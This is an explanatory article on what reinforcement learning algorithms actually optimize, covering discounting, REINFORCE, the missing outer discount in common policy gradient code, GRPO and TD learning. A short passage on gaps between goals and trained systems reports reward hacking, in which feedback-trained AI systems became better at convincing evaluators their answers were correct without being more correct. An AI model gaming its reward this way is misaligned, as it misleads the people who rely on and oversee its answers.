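# What reinforcement learning algorithms actually optimize, compared with what they claim to

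## What does a reinforcement learning algorithm claim to optimize, and where can it depart from the claim?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more frequent. Engineers have applied the method to board games, video games and robots, and it is now a standard stage in training language models. Papers and manuals usually say that such an algorithm maximizes a stated quantity, most often the expected sum of rewards. The code may actually maximize that quantity, a slightly different one, or, strictly speaking, none at all.

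### States, rewards and returns

At each time step the agent is in a state, the situation as the agent observes it, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for all its parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted. An episode is one run from start to finish.

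The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Many algorithms multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting therefore favours speed, and it also keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends.

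*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) uses a task small enough to work out by hand. The agent starts in state 1 and has two actions, here named "go" and "quit". Going leads to state 2 and gives no reward, while quitting ends the episode. In state 2, going gives a reward of 1 and quitting gives none, and the episode ends either way. Suppose the policy chooses "go" with probability 0.5 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2, and γ is 0.9.

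The value of a state is the expected return from there under the current policy. State 2 has value 0.8, and state 1 has value 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The action value, written Q, is the expected return after a particular action. In state 1, Q is 0.72 for going and 0 for quitting. The advantage is the action's value minus the state's value, and it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. In state 1, the advantage is +0.36 for going and −0.36 for quitting. In state 2, it is +0.2 for going and −0.8 for quitting.

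Two objectives dominate the literature for tasks that come in episodes. With $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$, they are the discounted and the undiscounted objective:

$$J_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big],\qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big].$$

For the policy above, the two objectives equal 0.36 and 0.4. Always going maximizes both here, but in other problems they can disagree. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 2 that arrives two steps late counts for only 0.5, so the discounted objective ranks it below an immediate reward of 1. Nota and Thomas remark that authors commonly state the discounted objective, although it matches few real tasks.

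### The gradient behind REINFORCE

A policy gradient method raises an objective $J(\theta)$ by moving θ a small step along the gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$. This gradient is hard to compute because θ affects the reward only by changing which episodes happen, and nobody can differentiate through an unknown environment. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) showed how to estimate the gradient without doing so, and named this family of algorithms REINFORCE.

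The derivation is short. Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of an episode τ and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$,

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ, so the environment drops out:

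$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives the action taken at step $t$. Averaging the quantity in brackets over the episodes we run gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning one that is right on average.

We can check this on the two-step task. Suppose each state has its own parameter $\theta$, and the probability of going there is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability of going is then one minus the probability, which is 0.5 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. Only the 40% of episodes that earn the reward contribute, so the average update is 0.4 × (0.5, 0.2) = (0.2, 0.08). Differentiating $J$, the product of the two probabilities, gives the same result.

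Two refinements cut the noise without changing the average. One counts only the rewards that follow an action, since an action cannot affect earlier ones. The other subtracts a baseline, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action chosen. With the state's value as baseline, each action's weight becomes its advantage. For the discounted objective the same derivation yields

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

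where γ appears twice, once inside $Q_\gamma$ and once as the outer weight $\gamma^t$, which popular implementations omit.

### A language model as a policy

When a language model is described in this frame, the prompt is the first state, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the next state is the text so far with that token added. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this token-level view from one that treats the whole answer as a single action with a single score. The score comes from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human ratings, or from a checker that compares the answer with a known solution. Because the score applies to the complete answer, developers almost always set γ to 1.

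If the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward on a prompt is the probability of a correct answer. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) therefore defines the goal of training with this reward as maximizing that probability, averaged over problems.

The algorithms in common use build on REINFORCE. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several steps on one batch of data and clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a variant that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. According to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), these additions are for stability, and PPO and GRPO "are essentially optimizing the same training objective" as REINFORCE. This is weaker than a claim of exact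 equivalence. Lambert notes that the derivations assume every answer comes from the current policy, which large training systems only approximate. Keeping the policy that generates answers exactly in step with the one being trained would slow these systems down too much.

### Three gaps between a goal and a trained system

Between what designers want and what a trained system does there are three separate places for things to go wrong.

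- **From the intended goal to the written reward.** The intended goal is what the designers want the system to do; the written reward is the function that the training code computes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Behaviour that scores well on the written reward and badly on the intended goal goes by the name of reward hacking.
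- **From the written reward to the update.** The code may change the parameters in a direction that differs from the gradient of expected reward.
- **From training to new situations.** A policy can behave well throughout training and still have learned the wrong lesson, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization.

Writers on AI safety tend to discuss flawed specifications and goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names these as two possible sources of misalignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names nearly the same two and adds that either can occur without the other. Neither paper lists the step from reward to update separately.

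Faults in the update rule should be distinguished from faults in the reward because they need different repairs. Improving the checker won't fix an update rule that weights the checker's scores wrongly, and if the reward is bad, a perfect update rule will only optimize it faster. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*. They reserve "reward hacking" for faults that come from an exploitable checker, and use "objective-level hacking" for cases in which distorted weights on individual tokens add a spurious term $\Delta J$ to the original objective $J$, so that training pursues $J' = J + \Delta J$. The extra term comes from the optimizer, if "optimizer" means the whole learning algorithm as implemented: update rule, estimators, sampling and settings.

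### The effective objective

The stated objective is the quantity that an algorithm maximizes according to its paper or manual. The effective objective is the function whose gradient the expected update follows, if such a function exists. Formally, it is a function $F$ with $\nabla F(\theta) = g(\theta)$ at every θ, where $g(\theta)$ is the expected update at θ divided by the step size.

The loss that the program computes and differentiates is usually a surrogate objective, a stand-in function for one fixed batch of data, so $F$ can't simply be read off the code. After each step the policy has changed, the next batch comes from the changed policy, and the program differentiates a new surrogate. Each step uses the gradient of its own surrogate, but there may be no single function whose gradient all the steps follow.

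GRPO shows how misleading the formula can be. Its scores within a group of answers sum to zero by construction. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that if one reads GRPO's formula, without the clipping and penalty terms, as an average over answers from the current policy, its value is zero for every policy. Its gradient would then also be zero, yet GRPO's update changes the parameters.

So the thing to examine is the average update as θ varies, with the sampling varying along with it. Three outcomes are possible.

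The update may be the gradient of the stated objective. REINFORCE with a single learning rate qualifies, as the numbers above illustrate.

An algorithm's average update may be the gradient of a function other than the one it claims to optimize. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse a procedure that samples answers until it has a fixed number of correct ones and then trains on those alone. Its average update is the gradient of the logarithm of the success probability $p$, or $\nabla p / p$. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time therefore gets nine times the weight of one it gets right 90% of the time. This matters when the network lacks the capacity to improve on every question. Suppose one change to the model raises the success probability on one question from 0.1 to 0.2, and another raises it on a different question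 from 0.5 to 0.7. The second change adds more to average success (0.2 against 0.1), but the first adds more to the average logarithm because it raises its question's logarithm by 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the second.

Alternatively, the update may not be the gradient of any function. If $g$ is the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its first component with respect to $\theta_2$ must equal the derivative of its second component with respect to $\theta_1$. In the same two-step task, undiscounted, if the parameter for state 2 has twice the learning rate of the other, these two derivatives are 0.04 and 0.08 at the policy used above. Because they differ, no function has this update as its gradient.

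In that last case, the update is (0.2, 0.16) instead of (0.2, 0.08), but it still increases expected reward, at a rate of 0.2² + 2 × 0.08² ≈ 0.053 per unit of step size. Williams proved the general result in 1992. When the learning rates are positive but differ between parameters, the average REINFORCE update has a positive component along the gradient of expected reward wherever that gradient is not zero. If all the rates are the same, the average update is a multiple of the gradient. Measuring the second parameter in different units would make the uneven update a gradient again, so whether an update follows the gradient depends partly on how one measures distance between parameter settings. Unequal rates are close to everyday practice, because Adam, the usual step-size rule for neural networks, scales each parameter's step separately. But Adam uses the gradients themselves to set the scaling,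 which Williams's theorem does not cover.

Temporal-difference learning, a method for estimating values, can also work without following a gradient. In its simplest form, it corrects one estimate of future reward towards another current estimate, which is called bootstrapping. Nota and Thomas note that its expected update is not generally a gradient, but that the method still converges to a solution with bounded error under standard conditions, including a linear estimator and data from the policy being evaluated.

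A mismatch between the stated and effective objectives is therefore not necessarily a failure. It may not even change the final result. Davis and Recht observe that if the network is expressive enough to answer every question correctly, the logarithm and the plain probability have the same optimum, although training may reach it by a different route. The size of the mismatch also depends on which objective is used for comparison. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) reports that researchers have often mistaken the update without the outer discount for the gradient of the discounted objective. It instead treats the same update, with no change to the code, as a biased approximation of the gradient of the undiscounted objective.

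A non-gradient update loses the standard guarantee that small enough steps will, on average, keep increasing some fixed quantity until its gradient reaches zero. Any assurance of improvement must then come from another argument, such as Williams's theorem for unequal learning rates. Without one, the outcome can be very bad. Nota and Thomas construct a task in which the update without the outer discount drives the policy towards the worst possible behaviour under both the discounted and undiscounted objectives.

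## What happens when the discount is dropped from the policy update?

The gradient of the discounted objective, as given in the previous section, uses γ twice: inside the action value $Q_\gamma$ and as an outer weight on each step's term. The inner discount shrinks a reward according to how long after the action it arrives. The outer discount, $\gamma^t$, shrinks everything the agent learns from an action according to how late in the episode it took that action. Common code keeps the inner discount and drops the outer one, so its average update is

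$$F_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Omitting the outer weight γ^t makes a large difference in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.37 at step 100 and 0.007 at step 500, but the code uses 1 at every step.

It is easy to drop the discount by accident. A typical program runs the current policy, stores every step in a buffer and draws its training batches uniformly from the buffer, so step 500 counts as much as step 1. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* (Wu, 2025) attributes the mistake partly to notation. Papers often write the gradient as an expectation of $\nabla\log\pi\,Q_\gamma$ without saying which distribution the states come from. A programmer who gives all visited states equal weight gets $F_\gamma$, but the formula is correct only if earlier visits get more weight.

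Philip Thomas pointed out the omission in a 2014 paper, *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, but left open whether the update without the discount might be the exact gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas later proved that, in general, no such objective exists.

### The two-state proof

Their proof uses the two-step task from the previous section, in which the agent must choose "go" twice to earn a reward of 1. Write σ for the logistic function and σ′ for its derivative. The agent goes with probability σ(θ₁) in state 1 and σ(θ₂) in state 2, and the two components of the code's average update are

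$$F_{\gamma,1}=\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\qquad F_{\gamma,2}=\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

The true gradient has a factor of γ in the terms for both states. The code computes the term for state 1 correctly, because that choice happens at step 0, where the outer weight is 1, and its reward comes one step later, which supplies the inner γ. The choice in state 2 is rewarded immediately, so its only γ is the outer one, which the code omits.

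If $F_\gamma$ were a gradient, its two cross derivatives would be equal, by the test from the previous section. The derivative of the first component with respect to θ₂ is $\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, while that of the second with respect to θ₁ is the same product without the γ. They differ by $1-\gamma$ times the product. Since σ′ is positive everywhere, they are never equal when γ is below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any objective, even within a small region of parameter space. For the policy used earlier (probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, with γ = 0.9), the update is (0.18, 0.08), while the true gradient is (0.18, 0.072), and the update's two cross derivatives are 0.036 and 0.04.

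The total change in an objective between two policies is the same whichever path the parameters take. Suppose we turn a policy that almost never goes in either state into one that almost always goes in both. The changes implied by the update add up to almost exactly 1 if we raise θ₁ first and then θ₂, but to almost exactly γ if we raise θ₂ first. With γ = 0.9, an objective for this update would have to differ between the same two policies by both about 1 and about 0.9.

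Nota and Thomas also show where the inconsistency comes from. They rewrite the update as $\sum_s d(s)\,\nabla V_\gamma(s)$, where $V_\gamma(s)$ is the value of state $s$ and $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ plus $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected number of later visits. Dropping the discount therefore counts each later visit as $1-\gamma$ of a start. How often the agent visits a state depends on the policy, but the update has no term for that dependence.

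None of this causes a problem in the two-state task, where $F_\gamma$ is the gradient of the undiscounted objective with its first component multiplied by γ. That amounts to a slightly lower learning rate for one parameter, and the agent still learns to go twice. The theorem also holds only in general, so there are exceptions. If every episode lasts one step, for instance, the outer weight is always 1 and dropping it changes nothing.

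### A task where the update leads to the worst policy

To construct a real failure, Nota and Thomas make several states share one parameter. The agent has two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and picks $a_1$ with the same probability $p$ in every state. At its first choice, the reward is +1 for $a_1$ and −1 for $a_2$. At its second choice, the immediate reward is −2 for $a_1$ and +2 for $a_2$, but the agent later receives +100 if it picked $a_1$ and −100 if it picked $a_2$. Always picking $a_1$ gives a total reward of 99, and always picking $a_2$ gives −99. Nota and Thomas set γ = 0, so $Q_\gamma$ contains only the immediate reward.

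Each choice contributes $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the values of its two actions. At $p$ = 0.5 this gives:

| Update | First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, without the outer discount | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Correct gradient, discounted objective | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Correct gradient, undiscounted objective | +0.5 | +49 | +49.5 |

Both correct gradients raise $p$, but the code lowers it. The same happens at every other value of $p$, because the code's total is always $-2p(1-p)$. The policy therefore moves towards always choosing $a_2$, which gives the lowest possible discounted return, −1, and the lowest possible undiscounted return, −99.

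At γ = 0, the second choice doesn't affect the discounted objective, while the undiscounted objective includes the later 100 points. The code matches neither objective, because it gives the second choice full weight but counts only the reward immediately after it.

Although this example uses γ = 0, Nota and Thomas say that long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher allow similar examples, and stretching the same task confirms it. With 100 steps between the two choices, 1,000 steps between the second choice and the final reward, and γ at 0.99, the correct discounted update at $p$ = 0.5 is about 0.5 − 0.37 = +0.13, while the code's update is still about −0.5. The shared parameter also has counterparts in practice, since any neural network shares parameters between states, and an agent that can't tell two situations apart has to treat them alike.

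In a less hostile task, the loss can be small. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2023) analyses a task in which the agent must take one action in the first state and the opposite action in the second, while its network can barely distinguish the two states. The code's update settles on a policy whose return is $4\gamma/(1+\gamma)^2$ of the best achievable, which the paper describes as much worse. The loss is 11% at γ = 0.5, but only 0.3% at γ = 0.9 and less than 0.01% at γ = 0.99. So the example shows that the update can settle on the wrong policy, but at the discount factors people actually use, that policy's return is almost the best achievable.

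### What the papers said about it

To see how well the field understood the omission, Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular open-source library. The algorithms were A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. All of them leave the outer weighting out of the policy update, but only one of the eight papers draws attention to this.

The A3C paper falsely calls the standard update an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return, and the ACKTR paper wrongly leaves the outer weight out of its definition of the policy gradient of the discounted objective. Nota and Thomas find three more papers misleading but not strictly false. The SAC paper has a different problem in its appendix, which acknowledges that policy gradient methods typically don't discount the state distribution but then says that they optimize average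 reward instead, citing Thomas's 2014 paper.

Thomas had shown a narrower result, limited to natural gradient methods, which rescale the gradient by how strongly each parameter affects the policy, on tasks that never end. His condition is that the distribution of states must not depend on the policy, which Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) describe as a strong condition in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Most reinforcement learning problems violate it, because the point of choosing good actions is usually to reach better states.

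In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas restrict the theorem to the average update under the current policy, summed over whole episodes, with exact action values. The theorem therefore does not show that all eight algorithms follow an update with no objective behind it, though the review might suggest this. It does not cover updates that learn from a store of old experience, rescale the gradient, or add a bonus for randomness (an entropy term). SAC learns from old experience and adds an entropy term. The theorem is also consistent with PPO and TRPO following the gradient of a surrogate objective for each fixed batch. All eight algorithms omit the discount weight, but each complete update needs its own analysis.

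### Why the shortcut works anyway

These algorithms have long worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas say that exactly why is still an open question. Zhang and colleagues approach the question by asking which objective the engineer really wants.

The undiscounted objective is usually the relevant one, since most papers report undiscounted scores. The outer weight should then be 1, as it is in the code. The code instead departs from theory in the inner discount, which is used to train the critic, the network that estimates values. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on simulated robots with critic discounts from 0.95 to 1, averaging 30 runs per setting. The best discount was always below 1, and a discount of 1 usually hurt performance, even though it is the only unbiased choice.

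Noise is part of the explanation, because a sum of a thousand uncertain rewards varies more than one in which later rewards count for less. To test whether noise is the whole explanation, the team gave the critic extra sampled transitions from each state to average over, which should reduce noise. This did almost no harm with a discount of 0.99, but with a discount of 1, performance dropped significantly in four of six tasks. The averaged targets depend on the critic's estimates for states it has not trained on, so the drop suggests that the critic generalizes worse when it must predict rewards far into the future.

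A further experiment replaced discounting with a sum of rewards that stops after a fixed number of steps. An intermediate cutoff usually worked best. But when the network had to learn the values for all 1,024 cutoffs, regardless of which one was being tested, the longest was almost always among the best. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a shorter cutoff helps partly because it makes useful internal features easier to learn.

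If the engineer instead wants the discounted objective, the outer weight belongs in the update. Zhang and colleagues restored it in a version of PPO called DisPPO. On 12 tasks, each pairing a simulated robot with a discount factor, ordinary PPO beat DisPPO on 8, even when the score was the discounted return. To explain this, they split the weight of 1 that the code gives each step into $\gamma^t$, which the theory prescribes, and a surplus of $1-\gamma^t$. The surplus may help only by giving the network more training. In a third version, a separate output of the same network learned from the surplus but was not used to choose the agent's actions. This version beat DisPPO on all 8 of those tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO on 5 of them.

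Then they built tasks where dropping the discount would mislead the algorithm. Once $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05, which takes 59 steps at γ = 0.95, the sign of every reward flipped. These late rewards barely affect the discounted return, but ordinary PPO gives them full weight. It performed much worse than DisPPO in 10 of the 12 tasks. Dropping the outer discount therefore relies on what the agent learns from late steps also applying to early ones. This suits standard robot benchmarks, because a robot that learns to run faces much the same problem at step 900 as at step 50. Success on them is weak evidence that dropping the discount will work on tasks whose later stages differ from the start.

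In Pan and colleagues' experiments on simulated control tasks, the update without the outer weight did much worse than the correct one. But their baseline used plain gradient steps, without the refinements practitioners usually add. Three of these closed most of the gap: a small learning rate, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter (RMSProp or Adam), and a penalty on moving far from the previous policy. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, hardly helped on its own. PPO also limits how far the policy moves on each batch, which may be why Zhang and colleagues saw so little harm from the missing weight.

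These techniques can't be said to remove the bias. In the one-parameter task above, the update points the wrong way at every value of $p$, so a smaller or rescaled step still goes the wrong way. Pan and colleagues also combined RMSProp with the penalty in five environments and measured the distance between the policies trained with and without the outer weight. The combination reduced the distance in all five, but any method that makes the policy move less will tend to do that. The scores are better evidence, but only in Inverted Pendulum and Reacher, where the missing weight did severe damage and the combination repaired it. In the other three environments, both versions of the plain method quickly got stuck at the same level.

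### What theory can guarantee without the outer weight

The strongest result in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is for tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state. The uncorrected update reaches the optimal value with any constant step size if every nonterminal state has some chance of being the starting state. This makes sense because, in a table, the outer weight changes only the size of the step each state's parameters take, not its direction. The worst-case task requires different states to update the same parameter, which can't happen in a table.

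For a common type of table they even derive which version is faster. Let $d_\gamma(s)$ be state $s$'s share of all visits when early visits count for more, and $d(s)$ its share when all visits count equally, both under the optimal policy. In the long run, the remaining error of the uncorrected update, divided by that of the corrected one, approaches the average of $d_\gamma(s)/d(s)$ over all states. (This assumes equal step sizes, a single best action in each state, and a corrected update whose state weights add up to 1.)

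Suppose two states receive 80% and 20% of the visits, and discounting shifts these shares to 90% and 10%. The ratio is the average of 90/80 and 10/20, or about 0.81, so the uncorrected update does better. If discounting instead shifts shares of 20% and 80% to 40% and 60%, the ratio is about 1.38 and the uncorrected update does worse. States that get little weight in the update slow learning, and the outer discount reduces the weight on states that come late. Dropping it therefore helps when the rarely visited states come late and hurts when they come early.

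The guarantee for neural networks is weaker. Wang and colleagues bound the gap between the two update directions by a constant times $(1-\gamma)$, so the gap vanishes as γ approaches 1. In episodic tasks, however, the constant grows with the square of a bound on the expected episode length. For episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, that part of the bound alone is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, which is too large to guarantee much. The stretched version of the worst-case task can therefore fail at γ = 0.99 without contradicting the theorem. In their experiments with small networks, the corrected and uncorrected versions generally became more alike as γ rose. At lower values, the uncorrected version sometimes learned faster, though in some settings of a cliff-walking task the corrected version improved faster at first.

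### Ways to restore the weight

The direct fix is to multiply each step's term by $\gamma^t$, as DisPPO does and as Wu recommends, though Wu adds that the incorrect versions need not cause significant errors. With this fix, at γ = 0.99, the agent learns almost nothing from steps after the first few hundred, even though they take as much work to collect as the earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues describe two alternatives from other groups. In 2023, Che and colleagues trained an additional network to predict the average correction for each state. A state that the agent reaches at step 10 in one episode and step 300 in another then gets a single intermediate weight, which makes the update less noisy. *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later extended this averaging to evaluating one policy with data from another. Tosatto and colleagues (2022) avoid the weighting by learning to estimate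 how the action values change with the policy's parameters. They then use this estimate to compute the policy gradient by averaging over starting states. Both alternatives require learning a second quantity, which introduces its own errors.

### Language models and γ = 1

When γ is 1, the outer weight $\gamma^t$ is 1 at every step, so dropping it changes nothing, and $F_1$ is exactly the gradient of the undiscounted objective. Language model training usually uses a γ of 1, in which case this mismatch doesn't arise.

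A developer who lowered γ below 1, for instance to favour shorter answers, would bring back the mismatch between the correct update and the one in the code. Suppose an answer receives a single score $R$ at its last token, $T$ steps after the first. The correct discounted update multiplies the gradient term for token $t$ by $\gamma^t\cdot\gamma^{T-t}R=\gamma^T R$, which is the same for every token. Code that omits the outer weight $\gamma^t$ multiplies the term by $\gamma^{T-t}R$ instead. At γ = 0.999 and $T$ = 1,000, the correct factor is 0.37$R$ for every token, but the code's factor would rise from 0.37$R$ at the first token to $R$ at the last. Lowering γ to penalize long answers would therefore also give later tokens in each answer more weight than earlier ones.

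Most convergence proofs for policy gradient methods assume γ < 1, so they don't cover the undiscounted case, γ = 1. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, examine what can go wrong in that case when episodes have no length limit. Suppose an agent in some state can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of −1. A policy that never leaves has value 0, while a policy with any positive probability of leaving will eventually leave and has value −1. The value therefore jumps when the probability of leaving reaches 0, so it has no gradient there for the method to follow.

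Optimal action values can also fail to identify the optimal policy. If leaving gives a reward of +1 and staying gives 0, both actions have an optimal value of +1, because an agent that stays for one more step can still leave afterwards. An agent that always stays therefore chooses an action with the highest value at every step but never collects the reward.

Lee and Ryu avoid the jump by considering only policies that give every action a positive probability, as the softmax output layer of a language model does. For these policies, whether the agent can keep returning to a state forever depends only on the environment, and the value changes smoothly with the policy. They also require total rewards to be finite, which a single score at the end of an answer ensures. They then prove a policy gradient theorem for γ = 1 and show that two tabular algorithms converge. One takes ordinary gradient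 steps but keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum, and its shortfall from the best policy that meets this minimum shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. The other, the natural gradient method, converges at the same rate with a constant step size and at a geometric rate with suitably growing step sizes.

Language model training normally caps the length of an answer, and with a cap the simple derivation of REINFORCE already gives the correct gradient at γ = 1. It is harder to determine whether following that gradient leads to the best policy. Lee and Ryu leave this question open for the cases closest to practice, which are the ordinary gradient with a softmax policy and neural network policies.

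## What do value estimates learned from other estimates aim at?

Nota and Thomas's theorem assumes exact action values, but many real programs use a critic's estimates. Any error in those estimates carries into the policy's update.

Monte Carlo methods train a critic after an episode ends by fitting its estimate for every visited state to the return that followed. These targets are right on average, but they are noisy and require finished episodes. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead corrects the estimate after every step, using the critic's own estimate for the next state.

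### The semi-gradient update

Write $V(s;w)$ for the critic's estimate, with parameters $w$. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, TD learning computes an error δ and updates the parameters with learning rate α:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s';w)-V(s;w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla V(s;w).$$

The target is $r+\gamma V(s';w)$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. TD learning treats this target as a fixed number, even though it depends on $w$. Gradient descent on $\tfrac12\delta^2$ would account for that dependence and take the step $\alpha\,\delta\,(\nabla V(s;w)-\gamma\nabla V(s';w))$. TD learning leaves out the second term, which is why it is called a semi-gradient method.

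The two-step task shows why this can be sensible. The true values are 0.36 for state 1 and 0.8 for state 2. If the critic's estimates are 0 and 0.5 and the agent moves from state 1 to state 2, the target for state 1 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With α = 0.1, TD learning raises the estimate for state 1 to 0.045 and leaves the estimate for state 2 unchanged. The full gradient would also lower the estimate for state 2 to about 0.46, further from its true value, because lowering the target also shrinks the error.

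Even in this example, the average TD update is not the gradient of any function. Per episode, it is $0.45\,V(2)-V(1)$ for state 1 and $0.5\,(0.8-V(2))$ for state 2. The cross derivatives are 0.45 and 0, but they would have to be equal for the update to be a gradient. The estimates still converge to 0.36 for state 1 and 0.8 for state 2.

### Where the estimates settle

Most critics can't store a separate number for each state. The best understood case is a linear critic, which computes a weighted sum of fixed features, trained on data from the policy that it evaluates. In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that TD learning converges in this case, to the solution of

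$$V=\Pi\,\mathcal{B}V.$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ replaces each estimate with its expected target, and Π replaces the result with the nearest function the features can represent, giving more weight to states the policy visits often. The solution is called the projected Bellman fixed point.

TD learning generally settles on estimates that are less accurate than the best available approximation to the true values. Suppose state A leads to state B with no reward, B ends the episode with a reward of 1, and there is no discounting, so both states are worth 1. A critic with one parameter $w$ estimates $w$ for A and $2w$ for B. The least-squares fit to the true values is $w$ = 0.6, but TD learning settles at $w$ = 0.67. For discounted tasks that never end, the root-mean-square error where TD learning settles is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest achievable error, a factor of about 7 at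 γ = 0.99.

The guarantee depends on where the data come from. The estimate for A is $w$, and its target is $2w$. If the program trains only on the step from A to B, each update raises $w$, which raises the target by twice as much, so $w$ grows without limit. Training on B as well prevents this, because those updates move B's estimate toward the final reward. TD learning with a nonlinear critic, such as a neural network, can diverge even on data from the policy itself.

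*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) gives a condition that rules this out for one kind of neural network. The network has two layers and is so wide that a distribution over neurons can describe it (the mean-field approach), and the update includes random noise and a penalty on large parameters. If the target stayed frozen, the critic would be solving an ordinary regression problem and would approach a unique solution, but that solution moves whenever the critic changes. The critic still converges exponentially fast to a single fixed point if ρτ, the strength of the pull towards the current solution, is larger than $L_p$, a constant that measures how sensitive the problem is to changes in the target. Earlier proofs for neural critics covered either networks that learn their own features or convergence of the final estimates, but not both.

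The noise and the penalty also shift the fixed point. If the network can represent the true values, the root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt{\tau D/(1-\gamma)}$, where τ is the noise level and $D$ measures how far the parameters that give the true values are from a bell curve centered at zero. The proof covers infinitely wide networks and continuous-time, averaged updates. In a small test on two simplified Atari games, ordinary TD learning deteriorated after early progress on Asterix, and regularization suppressed this deterioration. Ordinary TD learning was stable on Breakout. Settai and colleagues did not check whether their condition held in either game, and they measured progress by the squared TD error, which is a poor guide to accuracy.

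### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

The Bellman error ε of a state is the critic's estimate minus its expected target. The value error Δ is the estimate minus the true value. Engineers want a small value error but can usually measure only the Bellman error, because they don't know the true values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how the two are related:

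$$\varepsilon(s)=\Delta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s')].$$

When a critic's errors in successive states have the same sign, they mostly cancel in the Bellman error. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is too high by 1 in every state has a Bellman error of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If its errors alternate between +1 and −1 from one state to the next, the size of the Bellman error is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. The value estimates are equally wrong in both cases, but the second Bellman error is 199 times the first. Conversely, an average Bellman error of 1 can come with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

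Missing data can hide large errors in value estimates. Suppose all rewards are zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the dataset contains one step, from $s_0$ to $s_1$. A critic that estimates 99 for $s_0$ and 100 for $s_1$ has no Bellman error on this dataset, although both true values are zero. The dataset contains no step from $s_1$ that could contradict the estimate of 100.

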